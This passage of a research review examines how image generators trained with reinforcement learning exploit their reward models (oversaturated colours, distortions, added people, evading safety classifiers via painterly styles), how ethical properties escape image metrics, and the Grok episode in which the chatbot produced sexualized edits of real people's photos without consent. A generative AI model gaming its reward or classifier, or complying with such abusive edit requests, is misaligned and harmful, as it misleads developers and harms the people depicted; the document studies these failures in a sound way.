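| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The model trained on GenEval placed objects just as accurately without the penalty, but its image quality collapsed. Adding the penalty kept quality almost unchanged but made training take longer, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

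Without the penalty, the model converged on a single style and produced nearly the same image from different starting noise. The PickScore rows look harmless with or without the penalty because every score in the table is computed on one image at a time.

### Reward hacking in Janus-Pro

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared how different rewards affect the same generator. They trained the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece instead of by denoising. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge prompt alignment, or HPS and the detector together.

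Each run mainly raised scores related to its own reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered both measures of prompt alignment, and after about 1,200 steps that run's scores began to collapse. Training on the detector or the alignment judge raised alignment but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. PickScore and VQAScore, which Hong and colleagues hadn't used as rewards, did not improve consistently in any run.

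Training on HPS led to vivid, oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds. The detector and the alignment judge led to plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle and easy to recognize. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still oversaturated.

Models trained on any of the four rewards also produced distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training hadn't removed these distortions, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one was visibly distorted. They counted how often each score was higher for the undistorted image, with a tie worth half a point.

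| Score | Undistorted higher | Tie | Distorted higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-type aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, HPS's 53% is indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic score did worse than guessing, so training on it could make distortions more common. The detector and the alignment judge gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, and a tied score doesn't train the generator to draw the undistorted version. When their scores differed, they favored the undistorted image about three times out of four.

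The last row is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. ArtifactReward asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and scores the image by the probability of "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

A program repeatedly rewrote the question without retraining the model, using about 200 labelled images to find the model's mistakes. The final version covers lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If the 202 pairs overlap with the labelled images, the 80% accuracy is somewhat too high.

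They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four training setups. The table gives realism scores on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Alignment judge | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
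| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case, and agreement with the prompt usually improved slightly. Adding it to HPS lowered the aesthetic rating of the larger model's images from 0.653 to 0.582. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colours.

The table also shows mixed results for the original rewards. GPT-4o rated the small model as more realistic after training on any of them, even though the images had obvious distortions. The harm is clearer in the larger model, where HPS alone lowered both realism and agreement with the prompt. A weak generator may have so much room for improvement that even a flawed reward helps it overall. GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge, so a human comparison of the same images would be stronger evidence.

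### Combining several rewards

The simplest way to train on several scores is to maximise their weighted sum. A gain on one score can then offset a loss on another. With equal weights, if stronger colours raise the preference score by 0.3 and a missing object lowers the detector's score by 0.2, the total rises by 0.1.

Ba and colleagues measured this problem with four scores. CLIP and ICT mainly measure agreement with the prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preference. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised CLIP similarity by 7.3% but lowered HPS by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. When they trained on all four with equal weights, HPS improved on 83% of prompts, but the other three scores each improved on only about half. Changing the weights made little difference.

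Their own method avoids a fixed trade-off between scores. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Before training, the original model generates 50 images for each prompt, and the images that no other image dominates form that prompt's Pareto frontier. Training then moves the scores of worse images towards this frontier. Each prompt has its own frontier because the highest achievable score varies between prompts. A target score that suits an elaborate landscape may be unreachable for a plain spoon unless the model exploits the scorer.

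The method also uses GPT-4o to look for early signs of deterioration and drop the reward responsible. It dropped CLIP and HPS, which had predicted people's choices with 60% and 73% accuracy, and kept ICT and HP, which had reached about 88%. (ICT and one of the two datasets behind these figures come from earlier work by several of the same researchers.)

| Training method | Images better on both ICT and HP | Images better on all four |
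|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 26.6% | 12.7% |
| Weighted sum, best of four settings | 29.5% | 13.4% |
| Separately trained models, blended equally | 27.0% | 11.2% |
| Pareto method | 48.0% | 17.1% |

Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the Pareto method's images to those from a weighted sum of four rewards about 80% of the time, and to those from the HP-only model 61% of the time. The model trained on a single reward therefore did better against the Pareto method than the weighted sum did, which suggests that the quality of the scores matters more than their number. Even with the Pareto method, only about one image in six improved on all four scores.

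Rubric rewards replace the single preference score with explicit rules. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to propose rules that might explain human preferences in 256 pairs of images. They then used regression to keep the most predictive rules and give each one a weight. During training, a second vision-language model estimated the probability that an image satisfied each rule, and the reward was the weighted sum of these probabilities.

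They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on these rules and on ordinary preference models. The table shows scores for short prompts on two prompt-following benchmarks.

| Reward | TIIF | UniGenBench++ |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.3 | 61.0 |
| HPS v3 | 68.8 | 58.8 |
| Rules learned from HPS v3's preference data | 71.6 | 62.7 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 61.0 |
| Rules learned from PickScore's preference data | 70.8 | 62.4 |

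One prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPS v3, the generator added a person who was not in the prompt, and the image still scored high on HPS v3. The model trained on rules generated only the requested objects. In a small study with 20 prompts, 30 annotators chose the rule-trained model's images from four options 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

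The rules didn't help with everything. On UniGenBench++, the score for prompts that test grammar fell from 62.3 to 58.6 with the rules learned from HPS v3's data. The quality of the reward is also limited by the model that applies the rules. Qwen3-VL-8B, the judge used in training, picked the image people preferred about 62% of the time on a separate set of human preferences.

None of these methods can correct a fault that all the scores share. For example, HPS v2.1, HPS v3 and PickScore all give higher scores to attractive faces, so any positive combination of the three would reward a generator for drawing more attractive people. Rules learned from the same preference data could have the same bias. Wang and colleagues describe a more general form of the problem, in which an evaluator gives the same score to outputs that differ in ways people care about. A generator can then shift between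 those outputs without changing its score, and adding a second score helps only if it scores them differently. ArtifactReward helped because it detected a fault that the other rewards mostly missed.

### Demographic balance and safety as rewards

Hong and colleagues review nine image-training projects, one of which included a reward for fairness. *Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) based that reward on statistical parity, meaning that each group appears equally often.

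A reward for demographic balance needs a different design from HPS or GenEval, which score individual images, because balance is a property of a set. Suppose a model generates eight images of doctors, two of which show women, and the developer gives every image the set's score. In Flow-GRPO, the advantage $A$ would be zero for all eight images because their scores are equal, so the model would learn nothing from the reward.

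A developer could instead reward each image for its effect on the gender balance. If two of eight images of doctors show women, HEIM's gender-bias score is $|0.25 - 0.5| = 0.25$. Without one of the women it would be 0.36, and without one of the men it would be 0.21. Each image of a woman therefore gets a reward of 0.11 and each image of a man a penalty of 0.04, so training makes women more common. At four of each, all the images get the same reward, and training no longer favors either gender.

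This reward should improve the measured balance, but it also creates new ways to raise the score without making the images more balanced. Blurring the faces would raise the reward, since unclear faces lower a generator's measured bias, and varying the lighting would raise a reward based on HEIM's skin-tone score. A KL penalty would discourage large changes of this kind, but it would also discourage the intended change, because it favors staying close to the original model, which is imbalanced.

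Training could raise or lower the representation of groups that the reward leaves out. Suppose the original model draws ten male doctors, three of them Black, and after training it draws five men and five women. If the women are all White and replace men at random, the expected number of Black doctors falls from 3 to 1.5, while the gender score becomes perfect. Safe Stable Diffusion's results on HEIM show a similar contrast between gender and skin tone, though its safety steering may not have caused that contrast.

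A safety penalty is easier to build, since a classifier can check each image separately. But training would also exploit the classifier's errors. The classifiers in Qu and colleagues' tests often missed unsafe content in a painterly style, so a generator could reduce its penalty by producing the same content in that style. An aesthetic reward might push the generator toward a painterly style even without the penalty, as it did with the animal images in Black and colleagues' experiments.

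Safety rewards can also conflict with faithfulness rewards. Suppose a user requests a violent image. Drawing it earns 0.9 for faithfulness, and a harmless version earns 0.5. If the classifier always detects violence, any safety penalty above 0.4 gives the harmless version the higher total reward. If it detects only half of violent images, the penalty has to exceed 0.8. If there is a style in which the classifier never detects violence, no penalty is large enough, because the generator can draw the violent scene in that style and keep the 0.9.

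## Ethical properties outside the metrics

Suppose a company trains an image generator on a million illustrations without asking the artists. A year later, it licenses the work from all of them and pays for the past use. The deal doesn't change the network's parameters, so the model generates the same images and gets the same FID, CLIPScore, TIFA and HPS scores, although most people would judge the two situations very differently.

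More generally, an output metric is a function $m(P, X, R)$ of the prompts $P$, the generated images $X$ and, for some metrics, reference data $R$. If two models produce the same images for the same prompts, $m$ has the same value for both, regardless of how their developers obtained the training data. This is an inference from the metrics' definitions, not an experimental finding, and it has limits.

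Training data usually affects a model's images and sometimes leaves direct traces in them, such as an agency's watermark or a near-copy of a training picture. A near-copy shows that the picture was in the training set, but not whether its author agreed to its use. A lack of copies doesn't show whether authors gave permission either.

The argument also doesn't cover every number in a benchmark. Two of the metrics that Lee and colleagues chose for HEIM, run time and the share of prompts that DALL-E 2's interface rejects, don't depend on the image. A benchmark could add other inputs, such as an auditor's estimate of how much of the training data is licensed. The argument only rules out recovering such facts from the images alone.

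A metric that ignores consent does little harm unless training only on licensed images worsens the score. If the licensed collection is smaller, for example, the model trained on it might have an FID of 12 instead of 10. A team that selects by FID would then choose the model trained without permission, even though nobody on the team decided that a two-point improvement mattered more than consent.

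### Energy, identity and culture

Some ethical properties are measurable, but the common benchmarks cover them poorly. Energy use is the simplest example. HEIM records seconds per image, but energy is time multiplied by power, so a slower system can use less energy. A 700-watt chip that makes an image in 2 seconds uses 1,400 joules, while a 300-watt chip that takes 3 seconds uses 900, about a third less.

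Large differences in generation time still suggest differences in energy use. GigaGAN needed 0.14 seconds per image and Stable Diffusion 2 seconds, so GigaGAN very probably used less energy. But time per image leaves out training and can leave out discarded candidates. A service that generates 96 candidates and shows the user only the best one uses roughly 96 times the energy per picture shown, and a quality score computed on that picture includes the gain in quality but not the extra energy.

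HEIM's bias scores cover only gender and skin tone, which are a small part of how people differ. An evaluator could easily add age, and doing so can change the assessment of a model. When Cai and colleagues used GPT-4V to score imbalance, with lower scores better, DALL-E 3 got 0.33 for gender but 0.84 for age, a larger problem that a check of gender alone would have missed.

Identities beyond two genders are harder to measure. Adding a third label to a classifier would not solve the problem, because gender identity isn't visible in a face. The classifier would learn how its annotators expect non-binary people to look, and a generator could then score well by drawing that stereotype. Bouchaud (2026) used a two-gender classifier on profile pictures in *Grok Unleashed* and acknowledged that it ignores the diversity of gender identities. Asking members of a group to assess how a model depicts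 them would be slower but more meaningful.

For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) wrote 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates in ten countries. Four generators made 3,637 images, and three people from the relevant country rated each one. In 44% of ratings, the image fell short of what the rater expected. About half of these failures concerned only things the prompt had stated, 31% only things it had left implicit, and 18% both. A picture of a Hindu wedding, for example, might show the bride and groom but leave out the sacred fire.

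The share of implicit failures varies by country. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the raters' comments concerned something stated in the prompt, while in Japan and Iran only about one-third did. TIFA's questions cover only what the prompt states, so it would tend to miss a larger share of the faults in pictures of Iran than in pictures of Germany. A developer who relied on it would have less reason to fix the faults it missed.

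The best automatic judge, UnifiedReward, had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 with the human ratings of prompt alignment, not far below the raters' correlation of 0.38 with each other. VIEScore, which has GPT-4o explain its rating, reached 0.30, but its explanations averaged only 2.19 out of 5 for how well they matched the raters' complaints.

Cultural accuracy is already becoming a training target. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) trained a preference model on pairs of *CulturalFrames* images and proposed it as a reward for generators. In 83.5% of pairs, the model picked the image that people had rated higher, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore.

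Such a reward could also make pictures more clichéd. A generator might learn to put chopsticks on every table in pictures of China, because the detail usually raises the score and rarely lowers it. Chang and Chen's definition allows for variation within a culture, and they instruct their model to penalize generic stereotypes. However, in the *CulturalFrames* ratings, the presence of a stereotype correlated at only −0.21 with an image's overall score, so training on such scores would only weakly discourage stereotypes.

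### Facts that the image doesn't contain

An artist's consent and the working conditions of the people who label and rate images are facts about how an image came to exist. Lee and colleagues' consent form warned HEIM's raters that they might see violence, threats and sexually explicit content in a session of about 20 minutes. Stanford's compliance office decided the project wasn't human-subjects research, because it drew no conclusions about the raters, and let it proceed without further ethics review. Nayak and colleagues report paying their raters $10 to $15 an hour.

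Readers know these details because both teams published them. The results tables could have been the same even if the raters had earned a tenth as much and received no warning.

Image metrics also don't measure how a generated image affects artists' income. A draft gets the same aesthetic score whether an illustrator uses it to finish a commission faster or the client uses it and cancels the commission. Taylor and colleagues traced many of LAION's highest-scoring images to a small number of websites, including some where independent artists sell their work. A researcher would need sales records or a survey to find out whether those artists gained or lost customers.

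### Effects across many images and users

Suppose 1,000 cafés ask a generator for a logo, and each gets an attractive steaming cup in much the same style. Every image matches its prompt, and every owner may be satisfied. Only someone who compares logos across customers can see how similar they are.

A diversity score that compares several images for one prompt would detect part of this, but not whether several companies' models were growing alike because their developers had all trained on similar preference scores. *CulturalFrames* provides some evidence of a generic default style. Raters in Europe and South America struggled to find anything specific to their country in the images. In CLIP's embedding space, Imagen 3's pictures of Asian countries formed distinct clusters, while those of other regions did not. CLIP may simply separate Asian scenes more readily, but the raters' comments also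 suggest a default style.

Realistic generated images also reduce trust in photographs, an effect that can't be seen in any single image. If a reader sees 100 realistic pictures of a protest and can't tell which 30 were generated, the reader has reason to doubt all 100, including the 70 real ones.

Photorealism scores reward models for making generated images look real, the ability that erodes trust in images. HEIM's raters placed each image on a scale from "AI-generated photo" to "real photo", and a model scored highest when they took its images for real. This is a reasonable test of skill, but it counts successful deception as quality. Measuring how far trust has fallen requires surveys or experiments with viewers.

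### Grok and clothed images of real people

In late December 2025, many users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people, typically with requests such as "put her in a bikini". On 3 January, Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that users had done this on a mass scale, and quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" posted by Grok's account.

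Three organizations estimated how common such images were. Bouchaud, of the non-profit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 of Grok's images and used a Gemini model to describe them. The New York Times (2026) reviewed Grok's posts over a period that The Decoder reported as nine days in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, analysed a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, according to The Independent.

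| Organization | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| The New York Times | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% |

The figures are closer than they look. Women made up 81% of the people in AI Forensics' minimal-attire images, so about 43% of all its images showed women dressed that way, close to the newspaper's 41%. The CCDH's figure also includes men and children. The samples cover slightly different days, and with 20,000 images the sampling error is under one percentage point, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each organization counted as sexualized.

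None of these figures measures consent. An AFP story notes that the CCDH didn't say how many of the images lacked the subject's permission. The best evidence comes from Bouchaud, who found that when users mentioned Grok in a reply, they were replying to someone else's post 97.5% of the time. That figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests, but it suggests that few people were requesting edits to their own photographs.

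The table shows how each of HEIM's four toxicity measures would probably treat a picture of a real woman that someone else had edited to put her in a bikini.

| Measure | Probable result |
|---|---|
| NudeNet | Passes, because there is no nudity |
| LAION NSFW classifier | Could go either way, depending on how revealing the picture is |
| Blackout | Doesn't apply, because it records Stable Diffusion's own filter |
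| API rejection | Doesn't apply, because it records refusals by DALL-E 2 |

At most one measure would flag the picture, and it would be just as likely to flag an identical picture of a paid model in a swimwear advertisement. Whether swimwear is acceptable depends on where the image appears. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, therefore defines separate policies for settings such as family sites, lingerie advertising and medical reference.

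Lowering the classifier's threshold wouldn't help, because the harm doesn't depend on how much skin is visible. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, leaving a nudity detector with nothing to detect. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes Grok accepting a request to put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini. Even a detector that recognized the swastika would miss the wearer's identity, which is what made the picture so cruel.

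HEIM's prompts also contain no photographs to edit. When they name real people, a good likeness counts in the model's favour. The Historical Figures scenario consists of 99 names, such as Napoleon Bonaparte, and tests whether the model can depict these people accurately. This is harmless for people long dead, but the same ability lets a model make recognizable fake pictures of living people.

A benchmark could test for this kind of abuse by including the context in the scenario. The evaluator would supply photographs of volunteers who had agreed to the test, tell the system that the request came from a stranger, and record how often it refused. The result would show how the system handles an apparent lack of consent, but not whether a particular user had permission.

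Measuring Grok's sexual deepfakes by counting bikinis would have overstated how much the abuse had fallen. On 14 January X said it would stop users from depicting people in bikinis, underwear or other revealing clothes, but only where such images were illegal, according to Storyboard18's *EU opens probe into Elon Musk's X over Grok sexual deepfake images*. AI Forensics found that by then the share of images with people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to under 10%. But The New York Times found that Grok still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

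X first restricted image generation on 9 January, when it limited the feature to paying subscribers. Verified accounts produced 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics concludes that X monetized the restriction instead of removing the capability.

### Constructs and general benchmarks

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's 2021 paper *Measurement and Fairness* explains this kind of failure with ideas from the social sciences. A construct is something people care about but can't observe directly, such as a person's socioeconomic status. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as income. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting number captures the construct, and evaluators can check its several parts separately.

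A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct. HEIM includes nine prompts of the form "A photo of the face of a person with depression", which Lee and colleagues wrote to reveal stereotypes about mental disorders. But its only bias metrics are gender balance and skin tone. A model could draw every person with a mental disorder as dishevelled and menacing and still get excellent scores on both, if half were women and skin tones varied.

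Cai and colleagues' use of the term "value alignment" has a similar gap. Their system, Ethical-Lens, rewrites prompts and edits images, and they judge its value alignment by toxicity and bias scores. These scores may measure toxicity and bias well, but "value alignment" covers much more. For example, a generator trained entirely on work taken without permission could get perfect scores on both.

A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't also pick up something it shouldn't. The close correlation between HEIM's originality and aesthetics ratings is a warning sign that they lack it. Reliability is separate from validity and means getting the same result on repeated measurement. CLIPScore is highly reliable because it gives the same image and text the same score every time, but that doesn't make it a valid measure of prompt alignment.

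Jacobs and Wallach also include consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people use the measure. This is particularly relevant when a metric serves as an implicit objective. A nudity score might adequately describe a collection of images but become inadequate once a developer tunes a filter to lower it, because users can switch to requests that the score does not cover.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues, argues that no benchmark can measure general ability. Every dataset is a limited collection that particular people assembled for particular purposes, and calling it general hides their choices. Lee and colleagues cite the paper and don't claim full coverage, but a reader who sees only the word "holistic" could easily assume that their evaluation covers everything important.

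Li and colleagues designed Qwen-Image-Bench around what professional creators care about in their work, and artists helped write the prompts. This focus makes the benchmark easier to interpret, but it also limits whose interests count. The benchmark reflects artists' need for good pictures but ignores the fact that their own work may be in the training data. None of the five main scores covers consent, labour or energy.

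### Documentation, provenance and law

A defender of the metrics can reply that they were never meant to measure ethical properties. A speedometer isn't defective for failing to show whether the car's factory is safe, since inspectors check that separately. Image generation has comparable checks, although each leaves gaps.

Dataset documentation is the most direct way to report ethical properties that the metrics don't measure. HEIM comes with a datasheet, a standard list of questions about how a dataset was made, which covers funding, ethics review, consent and privacy. It discloses that face recognition might identify people in the generated images. But the creators fill in the form themselves, and some answers lack detail. For example, the answer to the question about errors, noise or redundancy in a collection of 500,000 prompts is "No". Few developers publish datasheets for the training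 data of current commercial models.

A licence is better evidence of permission, but usually only from whoever owns the copyright. A photographer can license a street scene without the agreement of the people in it. Contributors to a stock library may also have signed their contracts before image generators existed, when they couldn't have foreseen that their images would be used to train one.

Provenance marks are signals, hidden in the pixels or attached to the file, that identify an image as AI-generated. They help with trust, at least until someone removes them by taking a screenshot. They do little about consent, because a correctly labelled fake can still humiliate the person it shows. X also compares images with digital fingerprints of known abusive material, but that method is designed to find copies, and a generator makes a new picture each time.

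Incident reports can capture harms that nobody thought to test for, although only after they have occurred. They can also introduce errors. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes about three million images as non-consensual, but the CCDH had estimated the number of sexualized images, not how many lacked consent. Outside researchers could check such claims, but they need access. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into this kind of abuse.

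The EU's AI Act covers some facts that images can't show. Since August 2025, it has required providers of new general-purpose models, which can include image generators, to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of older models have until August 2027. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers, as The Next Web reported that month.

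These duties fall well short of requiring artists' consent. EU copyright law lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, so they can mine the work of an artist who has never heard of the opt-out. In the official template for the training summary, developers list the largest web domains they scraped rather than individual works, so a photographer can learn that a developer used a certain website but not whether it used a particular picture. The Act also requires providers to record a model's energy consumption, but only in documents meant for regulators.

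The Act does less to protect people depicted in Grok's images. It requires providers to make generated images machine-detectable but, as AI Forensics pointed out in January 2026, it doesn't regulate what the images show. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as gender-based violence. According to AI Forensics, it applied to Grok on X but not to Grok's own website and app, where users could still make more explicit images.

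On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. One question, quoted in Social Media Today's *EU Launches New Investigation Into X Over Grok-Generated Images*, is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before deploying Grok's features. Investigators can answer this from company records, without scoring any images.

Laws that do address the pictures often rely on the same visible features as the classifiers. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) explain in *BODYBENCH* that the US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers images in which a person is identifiable and specific anatomy is exposed. An edit that puts someone in a bikini would generally fall outside that definition.

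Legal action is also slow. In June 2026, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that explicit content was still on the platform. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, ten months after the public outcry (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). They argue that Musk's companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026).
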